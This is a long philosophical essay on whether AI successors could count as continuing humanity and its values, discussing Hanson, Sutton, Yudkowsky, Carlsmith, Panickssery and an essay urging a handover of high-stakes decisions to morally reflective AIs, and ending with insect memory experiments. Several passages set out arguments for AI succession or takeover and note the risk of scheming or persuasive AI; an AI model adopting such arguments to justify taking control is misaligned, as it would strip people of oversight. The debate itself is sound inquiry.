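People who warn that AI could wipe "us" out seldom explain who "we" are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli tries to work out which theories would let an AI count as one of us. He treats "us" as the sum of you, me and everyone else, rather than as a social whole with its own structure, so the answer depends on what kind of thing each individual is. Aristotle's approach is nearly the opposite. He held that a group's identity depends on more than who its members are, since the same singers can form different choruses.

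Sauchelli first argues that "us" probably shouldn't mean only *Homo sapiens*. Suppose environmental damage changes our descendants until biologists rightly class them as a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, appreciate our books and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some writers on AI risk would not call this our extinction. He therefore defines a property, H, shared by *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organism properly related to it. The relation can be partly cultural, so a later species might qualify partly because it can appreciate and develop what humans have made.

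H causes trouble for both main theories of what we are. People who think that we are minds, and could survive as uploads, can't define extinction as the loss of H, because an upload would lack H and still be one of us. Animalists, who think that we are organisms, would have to call it extinction if surgeons gradually replaced everything except people's upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts, even if the patients later decided to go back to flesh.

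Sauchelli then sets out what an AI would need on each view:

| What we are | What an AI would need to be one of us |
|---|---|
| Human animals | No non-biological AI could qualify |
| Organisms with property H | No non-biological AI could qualify |
| Minds that depend on living tissue | Consciousness, and the kind of tissue that supports it |
| Minds that any suitable material could support | Consciousness, and mental states that persist and connect over time |

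He doesn't argue for any of these views. He doubts that current AIs qualify, because he isn't yet convinced that a digital system could have the kind of consciousness that people have. But if the last view is right, "we" might not have died out in a world where only AIs remained. He imagines AIs that tried to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental catastrophe and failed. Oddly, theories that make memory essential also imply that an event that broke everyone's chains of memory could count as an existential catastrophe even if every human body survived.

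The conditions in the last row concern the AI's own mental life. Its memories and plans must connect with its own earlier ones, but the memories needn't be of human history and the plans needn't be ones that any human would like. A conscious AI that had hated people steadily for a thousand years would qualify, and so would a conscious alien that had never heard of Earth. These results fit Sauchelli's question, which is what belongs to the same kind as us. But two strangers can both be "one of us" without either continuing the other, so belonging to the same kind isn't enough to make an AI a continuation of humanity.

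### Definitions that make room for successors

Some philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include successors that are not biologically human. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) quoted in the post *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes that if people somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "the term 'humanity' in my definition should be taken to include them". He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth valuing.

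Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, requires less of a successor. If AI replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, this "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the AI had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. The successors need not come from humans, since Greaves also allows for mutations in a competitor species. By this standard, an intelligent and contented species with no connection to human culture would do as well as an AI trained on it. In a footnote, Greaves also accepts AI that feels nothing, as long as it creates large numbers of other beings whose lives go well.

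Ord and Greaves both define their terms to identify which disasters would be worst, and neither claims that an AI would continue humanity in some deeper sense. They also set different requirements for a successor. Ord's moral agents would at least respond to moral reasons, though they might draw conclusions from them no human would accept. Greaves's successors could flourish without caring about anything people care about now.

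### Descendants, pebbles and novels

Hanson makes the stronger claim that AIs are *literally* humanity's descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he answers critics who called this a silly metaphor because AIs have no DNA. He takes the word from the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which selection favours things that tend to cause similar future things with the same tendency, and those future things are their descendants. This can happen through DNA or through culture, and Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. He concludes that AIs count as descendants because they are now inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture.

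Hanson then argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Because future AIs don't exist yet, he thinks we should indulge them. In the Quillette essay, he calls hostility towards them a "huge evolutionary mistake" and compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people living in space eventually outnumber those who stay.

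Hanson defines "descendant" broadly. If someone kicks some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, he says, the later pebbles are technically descendants. So are the copies of a computer virus. A novel is a descendant of its author because it resembles the author in some ways, and if it leads other writers to produce similar novels, those writers and their books are also the first author's descendants.

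Hanson admits that the pebbles aren't worth much, because they share few features with the person who kicked them and friction soon stops them. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more features, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to spread widely in many circumstances. So being a descendant isn't enough, and the case for AI has to rest on these conditions.

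These conditions don't clearly support a successor that replaces humanity. Human children are descendants too, so an AI that displaced them would do badly on the condition about harming other descendants. The condition about spreading favours whatever spreads best, and a computer virus that could alter its own copies might do better on it than a great novel. If the condition about inheriting features is judged by counting shared features, a parody that copies a novel's plot, characters and style would be a close descendant of the novel, even if it mocked everything the author believed.

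A reader replied under the post that evolutionary biologists don't use "descendant" so broadly. Hanson can answer that by saying what he means by the word. But the reader also objects that Hanson hasn't argued why anyone should *care* about AI descendants, and this is harder to answer. Instinct and tradition have led people to care about their children, and calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people care about them too.

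On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) makes a related objection by asking which lineage Hanson means. AIs would probably inherit memes, the units of culture that people copy from one another, but not human DNA. If AIs displaced people, the memetic lineage would flourish while the human genetic lineage ended. The post argues that people who object to this are not making an evolutionary mistake, because they are defending the lineage that would end. It adds that Hanson's scheme would also count the gut bacteria that people excrete as their descendants.

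That seems right, but it still assumes that evolutionary success tells people what to favour. A couple who decide not to have children do badly by Darwinian standards but may have made no mistake. Selection explains why some habits became common without showing that they are wise.

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on the word. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he argues that fears about AI come from the way faster change sets generations against each other, and have little to do with how artificial our descendants will be. Similarly, in another exchange on Overcoming Bias, a participant tells someone who wants AIs to share human values that people already accept biological descendants who don't. This is a fair challenge to anyone who holds AIs to a stricter standard than grandchildren. But people who hope that human values will last can't take comfort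 in it, because its premise is that those values may not.

### Kinship as a choice

Sutton doesn't think the facts settle whether AIs are kin. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how people should feel about AI succession. Sutton considers it inevitable that AIs or augmented humans will take over, because no single body runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the resources and power. But he says "It's our choice" whether to call AIs our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they aren't us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

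Patel replied that counting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't necessarily give people reason to feel comfortable. Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

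Patel suggested raising AIs as sensible parents raise children, giving them robust values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he saw no reason that should stop anyone from giving a child a good education. Sutton accepted that parents teach general principles, and added that he wanted change to be voluntary. He still expected children to develop values that their parents find strange.

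Patel's point about the Nazis seems decisive against anyone who treats kinship as a guarantee. If people can make AIs kin just by deciding to call them kin, the decision is no evidence of what the AIs will do. A defender could cite adoption, where a decision does create real kinship, but adoptive parents influence a child's values by looking after the child for years. They would have little influence if they signed the papers and left.

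Sutton's expectations about technology also weaken the argument from memory. He thinks systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models, which learn from human text. He points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor by not using human knowledge. If he is right, the AIs that eventually take over may have learned little from the human record.

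### Artificial heirs with selected values

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose building heirs as a fallback in case climate change or an incurable virus slowly makes human extinction unavoidable. They hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value, and that if people can't save themselves, they should try to pass on some of that value. The heirs would be humanoid robots that learn to imitate people, like the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* who studies a sick girl in order to replace her if she dies.

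In this plan, the heirs receive memories and values separately, so Lavazza and Vilaça clearly don't expect the memories to supply good values. A robot that succeeds a particular person would receive many of that person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Its makers would infer the person's character from his or her history. They would also give every robot other traits, presumably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate. The robots would also learn not to pick up people's antisocial tendencies.

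Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm choose which traits and which people to copy, because cultures and religions disagree too much to settle the choice through ordinary politics. Voters could first decide to trust the algorithm, which Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training on general characteristics such as prosocial attitudes and non-violence. But the people who picked those characteristics would already have answered much of the disputed question of what to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça also concede that a population of kind, submissive robots might not make the best society, and that robots able to learn might turn aggressive if energy ran short.

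In one passage, they come close to the argument from memory. They consider a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity before the heirs are ready, and say that it "would certainly incorporate much of what humans have been and done". They admit that nobody can know whether it would be the successor people wanted. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler is less hopeful, and sees little reason to expect the right qualities in a system that its makers designed purely as a tool. One example is an AI that infects everyone with cancer to find a cure faster, though it would presumably know a great deal about human beings.

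Erler's main worry is that the robots would probably lack consciousness. He grants that an unconscious AI could perhaps be psychologically continuous with a person, if beliefs, desires and memories are just states that play certain roles in producing behaviour. A person might then survive human extinction as a "zombie" with no experiences, and might even benefit, if knowledge and friendship are good for someone who feels nothing. But Erler doesn't find these assumptions fully persuasive. He asks how many people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if they could finish writing an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read.

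Lavazza and Vilaça accept that unconscious heirs would preserve only part of what is valuable about humanity, but add that the heirs might one day restart sentient life. How much that part is worth depends on whether acting as a kind person would has value when nobody feels anything. Erler thinks the case would be much stronger for conscious heirs that had inherited people's better qualities.

### Preferring one's own kind

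Even conscious and kind successors would not satisfy Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify, but she objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

Panickssery imagines chimps that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She contrasts this with the slow evolution of chimps into humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). She accepts such gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and is endorsed by it. She might also accept a much faster simulation, in which uploads of her family and all their descendants lived full lives. She is less sure about editing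 her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but she thinks she might agree if she could seriously reflect on every step.

A commenter objects that people needn't act on a hardwired preference, since he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. He adds that people can love beings who aren't their relatives and might come to love an artificial successor. Panickssery says in the comments that she doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she does expect that most of them also want their own descendants to exist.

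Sauchelli makes a similar objection to the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who includes human bodies in her definition of humanity partly because people may care that human bodies go on achieving things. He thinks kinship should guide policy only if there is a strong enough reason why it should matter. Mogensen describes one possible reason that doesn't depend on instinct in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, where he notes that some philosophers think existing things of value, including humanity, deserve conserving. Someone who would refuse to swap an old cathedral for a slightly better new one has the same attitude.

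The llamas have good values but don't continue the chimps. Human evolution shows that a lineage can also continue without keeping its values, since the apes from which humans descend would hardly recognise what humans care about. Panickssery's requirement that each generation endorse the next protects against this better than ancestry does, but a long series of small changes could still lead to an outcome that the first generation would have hated.

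### Which senses of "continuing humanity" leave values open

A successor could be the same kind of thing as us, descend from us, be called "humanity", or remember everything in the human record, and still care about nothing that people care about. The continuation of humanity in any of these senses therefore does not establish whether human values have survived.

Aristotle's sense is different if a constitution includes the end that a community pursues, because a successor with other ends would not be the same city. Panickssery's endorsement requirement also limits how values may change, at least from one generation to the next, and Ord's moral agents must at least respond to moral reasons. But the more a definition requires of a successor's values, the more we must know about them before we can say that humanity has continued in the successor.

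## How far values can change and still be the same values

Anyone who hopes a successor will keep human values has to say which values those are, because people have never agreed on them. Values also change over time. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Robin Hanson lists what would upset the ancients about modern life: we have stopped worshipping their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about devotion to our families.

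Some values seem to have changed less. A commenter under Katja Grace's LessWrong post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mentions a child's laughter, music, stories, a good meal and spring sunshine on the skin, and thinks that histories of cultural conflict neglect this shared core. Keeping all human values unchanged is too strict a test for a successor, since every human generation would have failed it, but a successor that enjoyed music and kept slaves would pass a test that covered only the shared core.

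### Three things a successor could inherit

One candidate for what must carry over is whatever people now care about, such as their children, fairness and freedom from pain. Another is the capacities and methods people use to revise their values, such as arguing, noticing their own inconsistencies, and coming to sympathise with someone they had ignored. A third is that the people who held the earlier values would endorse the change, whatever the later values turn out to be.

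A successor could pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Case | Keeps present values | Keeps the methods of revision | Earlier holders would endorse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI enforces the moral opinions of 2026 for ever | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Aristotle hears the arguments against slavery and gives up his defence of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| People who want as much happiness as possible have heirs who argue themselves into wanting an empty universe | No | Yes | No |
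| A devout community designs heirs who cannot doubt | Yes | No | Yes |

An existing moral view could favour the empty universe. Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering, and a universe with nobody in it contains none. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness instead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the two groups think in similar ways and even share blogging communities, yet at the extreme one seeks bliss and the other nothingness. Keeping the founders' methods of thinking therefore doesn't guarantee an outcome they would accept.

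Values can change and still count as preserved if their earlier holders could accept the change, but their answer can depend on whether they are asked before or after hearing the arguments for it. Aristotle would have refused to give up slavery at first, and could accept the change only after hearing those arguments.

### What it takes to hold a value

It might seem that people could at least write down the content of their present values and give the list to the successor. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Equality and Tradition*, gives an account of valuing that explains why this wouldn't be enough. As Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets it out, someone who values a thing for its own sake must:

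1. believe that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. be prone to a range of emotions about it, depending on the context;
3. experience those emotions as appropriate;
4. tend to treat considerations about it as reasons for acting.

Someone who values opera, for example, feels ecstasy at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. She doesn't find either reaction silly, and she gives opera some priority when she plans her week.

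A list of human values would give an AI successor at most the belief that the things on it are valuable. Kubala mentions the Icelandic sagas, which a reader can judge valuable without being emotionally invested in them. A successor could regard everything on the list the same way. It might not even share the belief, since it could simply record that humans hold it.

Emotions also help people interpret the items on such a list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) criticises plans to give an AI ten commandments. He represents human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives. Even if the commandments conveyed rough versions of the first ten, the AI would disregard the rest, so it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. He adds that most such plans would convey only moral statements, without the emotions that give those statements a common-sense meaning.

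Kubala agrees that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it, but argues that they can also value something without believing it is valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the players and feels frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final. When asked whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no. Kubala argues that Rafael probably values football, and not only the buzz of the tournament, if he keeps watching after it ends. He also points out that Rafael's emotions are about the matches.

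If Kubala is right, researchers who compiled a list of values by asking people what is valuable would miss some of what those people care about. He may be wrong about Rafael, but even his opponents accept that valuing takes emotions and dispositions as well as beliefs.

### Hanson's case that values can drift without limit

Hanson denies that humans have a stable set of values for AI to threaten. In his view, cultures compete, and those that grow, persist and attract imitators spread their values. When foragers became farmers, they came to value hierarchy and obedience. Growing wealth has since eased the pressures that made farmers' values useful, so people now behave like farmers at work and more like foragers at home. According to Lantz, Hanson also says that argument has had little to do with these shifts, since people mostly go along with their world as it changes.

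Hanson expects values to keep changing even without AI, and he sees no point at which the change must stop. He thinks even a society made up only of digital copies of human minds would become strange. He thinks AIs will start out much like us, because acting as though they share their customers' values will help them succeed as products. Adults put similar pressure on children, who eventually acquire the values they had to act out. He therefore sees a double standard in asking more of AIs than of grandchildren.

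Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds, but says that part of it "is simply fear of change". In the debates, he suggests that most fear of AI may be fear of change. He himself fears that people will coordinate globally to prevent change and so keep civilisation in the solar system until it decays.

Hanson also asks how anyone could decide what to preserve. A man who loves a particular song might not mind losing it as long as people still liked hip hop. He might not mind losing hip hop if there were still music, or losing music if people still enjoyed something as complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson can find no principle for deciding where to stop.

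### Whether unlimited drift is a reason to relax about AI

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who debated Hanson, answers that people already have reason to preserve whatever they value, so they need no further principle. This seems right, since someone who can't decide whether he cares about hip hop or about music in general can still be sure he would hate a world without music.

She also distinguishes values that serve some further purpose, which change a lot, from core values such as experiencing happiness, which may not. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food instead of broccoli, for example, but she doesn't want to stop caring whether she enjoys her food. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people don't know which of their goals are fundamental. They can't tell, for instance, whether they seek profit in order to be liked or the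 reverse.

Grace admits the uncertainty, but she is fairly sure she would see no value in a world where nothing happens except a number in a ledger getting bigger. Hanson says that if experience is what's missing, engineers could cheaply add it to every AI, and buyers would pay a little extra for a cook or chauffeur with feelings. Grace doubts that conscious joy would be so cheap to add, and suspects that people might prefer servants without it. Hanson offers no evidence that experience would be cheap to add, though much of his answer depends on that claim.

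In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith grants Hanson's account of history for the sake of argument. He argues that if human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, people who care about the future have a reason to exert *more* control over it, including over their own descendants. Unlimited drift would make the threat from AI less distinctive without reducing it or any other threat.

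Hanson often points out that we are here because our ancestors did not foresee how strange the future would be and vote to prevent it. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad not to have been given other values. If people accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad too. He thinks the better question is whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more like theirs. On a traditional view they would, because someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he would see that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, since he denies that reasoning drives most changes in values.

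Nobody can bring Aristotle to the present to see how he would judge it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, another of Hanson's opponents in Lantz's account, imagines Plato spending a decade here and coming to find it ordinary. That might happen, but it could show only that Plato had become used to the present, as people can become used to a tyranny without endorsing it.

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that training will fit AIs into the human economy to claiming that their values will be relevantly like ours. The dispute mostly depends on this step. Even if human values will drift without limit over ten thousand years, people could reasonably fear AI in particular if it started out with none of them. The loss might then come within a lifetime, before anyone could argue with the successor or influence it. If AIs do start out about as close to us as our children,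 Hanson's charge of a double standard is much harder to answer, although the speed of change would still matter. Experiments on AI models could partly answer how close they start.

In another answer to Hanson, Lantz suggests that people who fear AI are really worried about catastrophes, places in the space of possible values where a civilisation could get permanently stuck. He compares these catastrophes to rocks in front of a canoe, and Hanson's subject to distant shores. The global regime that Hanson himself fears, which would never let anyone leave the solar system, is one such catastrophe.

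### How losing one value could spoil the rest

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a successor might keep nearly all human values and still create a worthless future. He imagines a mind that lacks only boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

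Yudkowsky doesn't think that losing just any value would be this bad. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst. But if he is right about even one of them, we can't judge a successor by the proportion of human values it keeps, because it could keep most of them and still lose the one that mattered. The earlier count of psychological links has a similar problem, since a successor could score high on it after losing nearly every value.

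He also answers people who would happily let the future develop its own values. They usually imagine strange beings with rich lives, and so rely on human standards of what is strange and rich. A change can only be judged an improvement by some standard, and he thinks ours exists only in human brains. Someone who gives up an old rule for a better one is still following some higher rule. If a successor inherited none of these standards, he expects it would fill the universe with something like paperclips.

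Carlsmith looks for a more general argument behind these examples. The best he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody pursues the measure hard enough. Two sets of values can imply the same choices in every familiar case but different ones when a powerful mind takes each set to its extreme. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end on opposite sides of the map.

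Humans differ from one another in what they value. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, his friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a paperclip-making AI would be, and most humans are similarly dangerous to one another. Someone who followed this reasoning far enough would trust only himself as he is now, since even reading a book might change him slightly. Yudkowsky could reply that humans would agree if they reflected, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

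The objection shows that the argument depends heavily on one mind, or one set of values, controlling everything and pursuing its aims without limit, though it doesn't show that value is robust. A successor population that included some minds incapable of boredom would be in less danger if those minds had to share the universe with others who could get bored. The examples of boredom and consciousness are more convincing than the general claim because they explain what would go wrong.

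### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. He doesn't conclude that present values should be fixed for ever. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so handing Fred box A would fulfil his request without giving him what he wanted.

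Yudkowsky means the same reasoning to cover moral mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from what Fred really wants. He hopes the same method would catch the moral errors of whole societies, such as the acceptance of slavery in the past.

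Yudkowsky names three ways in which it can be hard to say what someone would want:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person could grow in many directions.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's extrapolated wishes by their distance from what the person wants now. The person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it, would need a long education before a medium-distance wish seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky gives long-distance wishes more weight as reasons to forbid actions than as reasons to require them. For example, if our unimaginably advanced selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake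 for reasons we can't grasp, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes now, but not to make everyone eat them.

One difficulty is that there may be no single thing that humanity would want. Yudkowsky himself says that different possible versions of Fred, each given years of education, would probably build different AIs. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists indeterminacy among the problems for any view on which an idealised version of you determines what you should value. A woman might end up with different values depending on whether she studied philosophy before or after having children. Deciding which version of her is ideal requires a standard, but the ideal version was supposed to provide that standard.

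Yudkowsky's plan is for the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave other matters open. If their wishes are too chaotic, the AI should stop visibly and safely. That is a sensible precaution, but if the AI stopped, the procedure would not determine what a successor should value. Yudkowsky was tentative about the proposal and wrote that he might scrap it in 2005.

### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

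The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would go further and let AIs revise values. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AIs will probably become more virtuous, more intelligent and quicker than people, and should then make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

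The handover would have to wait until the AIs met six conditions. People would need strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, and the AIs would need to be good at philosophy, willing to keep revising their values, and consistent enough to change their minds only for good reasons. They would also have to be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and to have done well at lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company. According to the essay, present AIs are not consistent enough.

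Much of the argument is against locking in present values. Almost every past society accepted some practice that now seems monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything right. Fixing our values for ever would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. But if we don't fix them, competition will favour whichever values spread best, and these may be neither like ours nor good. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that values will become alien with or without reflective AIs, unless people accept a frightening kind of lock-in, so alien values aren't a drawback specific to reflective AIs.

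Values can become more or less alien, with or without people's consent. The essay considers one intermediate option, in which present human values would govern the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. That would protect many people from a future they didn't want. But dividing up territory doesn't settle how far the AIs' values could change before they stopped being a development of ours.

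Bentham's Bulldog expects people to resist the AIs' most important advice. Most people care little about the suffering of wild animals, for instance, and Bentham's Bulldog predicts that they would ignore a superintelligent AI that told them it mattered. People already make the moral changes they are least opposed to, so the changes left for AIs to recommend would tend to be the least welcome. This is a reason to give the AIs power rather than consult them, but it also means that the people handing over that power would often not endorse how the AIs used it.

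The essay answers that people have reason to do what they would want if they reflected. Someone about to drink a glass of poisoned water has a reason not to, even if she doesn't know about the poison. But she already wants to stay alive and only lacks a fact. A person who would come to value something entirely new after a thousand years of reflection isn't clearly in the same position. Bentham's Bulldog would say that if there are objective moral truths, that person ought to care about them. That may be so, but AIs that followed those truths would then be right without having preserved the person's values.

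Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which the essay quotes with approval, allows for both possibilities. The company hopes Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if one exists. If not, it wants Claude to follow any privileged "basin of consensus" that would emerge from endorsed growth of humanity's moral traditions. If there is no such basin either, it wants Claude to follow the ideals in the guidance, as people committed to them would refine them. The second and third options depend on endorsement, but the first would apply even if nobody now alive could accept the result.

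In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favours a more modest role for AI. He thinks developers could train AIs to help people reflect on their values and consider the consequences for others, without promoting one moral view. Humans would still revise their values themselves, though on Bentham's Bulldog's view they would probably not revise them enough.

### Telling revision from replacement

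If an AI's values have changed, its designers will want to know whether it has revised human values or replaced them. It helps to ask what the change was based on. Fred switches to box B because he already wanted the diamond. If Aristotle had rejected slavery because he saw that enslaved people could reason as well as he could, his existing respect for reason would have led him to the new view. A change based on nothing the earlier person cared about looks more like replacement, even if the new values are better.

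The earlier person's agreement matters too, but it is easy to ask for it at the wrong time. Aaronson says that his two-year-old self had no conception of most of what he now values, so a toddler couldn't have endorsed the change in advance. Asking only afterwards is no better because, as Carlsmith notes, the person who answers already has the new values. Aaronson instead relies on a chain in which he identifies with his thirty-year-old self, who can identify with his twenty-year-old self, and so on. That works for a child growing up, but like Panickssery's chain of generations, it doesn't limit where the steps can lead.

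Yudkowsky's notion of distance suggests a better test. A change is a revision if someone could explain it to the people who held the earlier values, perhaps over years, and they would accept it for reasons they could understand and check. It is a replacement if they could accept it only after somebody had altered what they cared about. Some cases will be hard to classify, because a long education changes a person as well as informing her.

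A superintelligent AI makes even this test hard to apply. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything could get people to agree to any change, so their agreement would no longer be evidence that the change was good. People would need ways to hear opposing arguments, refuse, and later change their minds. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Such a process would help only if the people using it could still disagree with the AIs.

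By this standard, an AI that gave up a human prejudice because it cared about fairness would be revising human values. If it gave up fairness because competitors that didn't care about fairness were growing faster, it would be replacing human values, even if the change took a thousand years and nobody noticed a break.

### Values that nobody feels

This leaves open whether a successor has to feel anything. On Scheffler's account it does, because valuing something includes having emotions about it and experiencing them as appropriate. The definition of values used here doesn't require feelings, so an AI without consciousness could perhaps meet it if it protected people reliably, gave good reasons for doing so and didn't treat their welfare as a means to some other goal.

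But many human values are about experience. People want friends who enjoy their company, and they want their children to be happy, not just to act happy. An unconscious AI could serve these values by looking after conscious beings. If it replaced all of them with systems like itself, there would be no happy children, even if it imitated every human custom. An unconscious successor might therefore continue human values when it acts on behalf of others, but it couldn't preserve everything that people hope to pass on.

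In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander lists what would make him more willing to accept AI as humanity's successor, starting with consciousness. He thinks that erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. Any mind clever enough to outcompete us may turn out to be conscious, but he worries that consciousness is limited to a few kinds of information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and he sees nothing resembling them in existing AIs.

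The rest of his list reads as follows:

- The successors should be distinct individuals, because a group of AI copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
- They should care about art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maker would study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a mind built for one goal might have no use for it.
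- Some people hope that humans will merge with AIs. Alexander doesn't expect this to happen by default, since people have never merged with their tools, and human chess players eventually stopped adding anything to chess engines.
- The successors should not take over by force.

These requirements are broad, near the top of Hanson's ladder, which runs from one song to anything like music. Alexander accepts that the successors' art might be as incomprehensible to us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In his optimistic story, the successors also remember their human forebears fondly, but he doesn't list memory as a requirement.

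He would be uneasy about a successor that used force, even if it did well on every other point. He imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, but he would still want humans to defeat them, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. If the same aliens came in peace, they could meet most of his requirements without having inherited any values from us.

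## Animal experiments on whether learning survives a rebuilt nervous system

Biologists have tested whether learning survives a rebuilt nervous system by training insect larvae and retesting them as adults, and by training flatworms, cutting off their heads and testing them once the heads have regrown. Many people suppose that a caterpillar dissolves inside its pupa. If its brain did, nothing it had learned could last there. Some of the animals in these experiments later behave as though they remember, and others don't. The argument from memory draws on the positive results, which also give some idea of what kind of thing lasts, and that matters more for values.

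### Moths that avoid an odour they met as caterpillars

Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, trained caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm moth, *Manduca sexta*, to avoid ethyl acetate, a chemical that many fruits give off. The caterpillars were in their fifth and last stage before pupation. Up to ten at a time sat on a conductive gel while scented air flowed over them for twenty seconds, and each received a shock of 16 to 18 volts during the last ten seconds. The experimenters repeated this once an hour, eight times in one day.

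The next day, each caterpillar spent ten minutes in a dark Y-shaped tube, with scented air coming from one arm and ordinary air from the other. An observer noted where it ended up without knowing which treatment it had received. The caterpillars then pupated, and the moths took the same test three days after emerging, which was four to five weeks after the training. Other groups received only the odour, only the shock, or neither, and one group was trained earlier, in the third larval stage. The table gives the number of animals in brackets.

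| Treatment | Choice as caterpillars | Choice as moths |
|---|---|---|
| No odour or shock | No preference (46) | No preference (31) |
| Shock only | No preference (43) | No preference (23 or 28) |
| Odour only | No preference (29) | No preference (23 or 28) |
| Odour and shock, fifth stage | 78% chose ordinary air (41) | 77% chose ordinary air (27) |
| Odour and shock, third stage | 81% chose ordinary air (32) | No significant preference (15) |

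(The article's text and its figure caption swap the sizes of the shock-only and odour-only groups of moths.)

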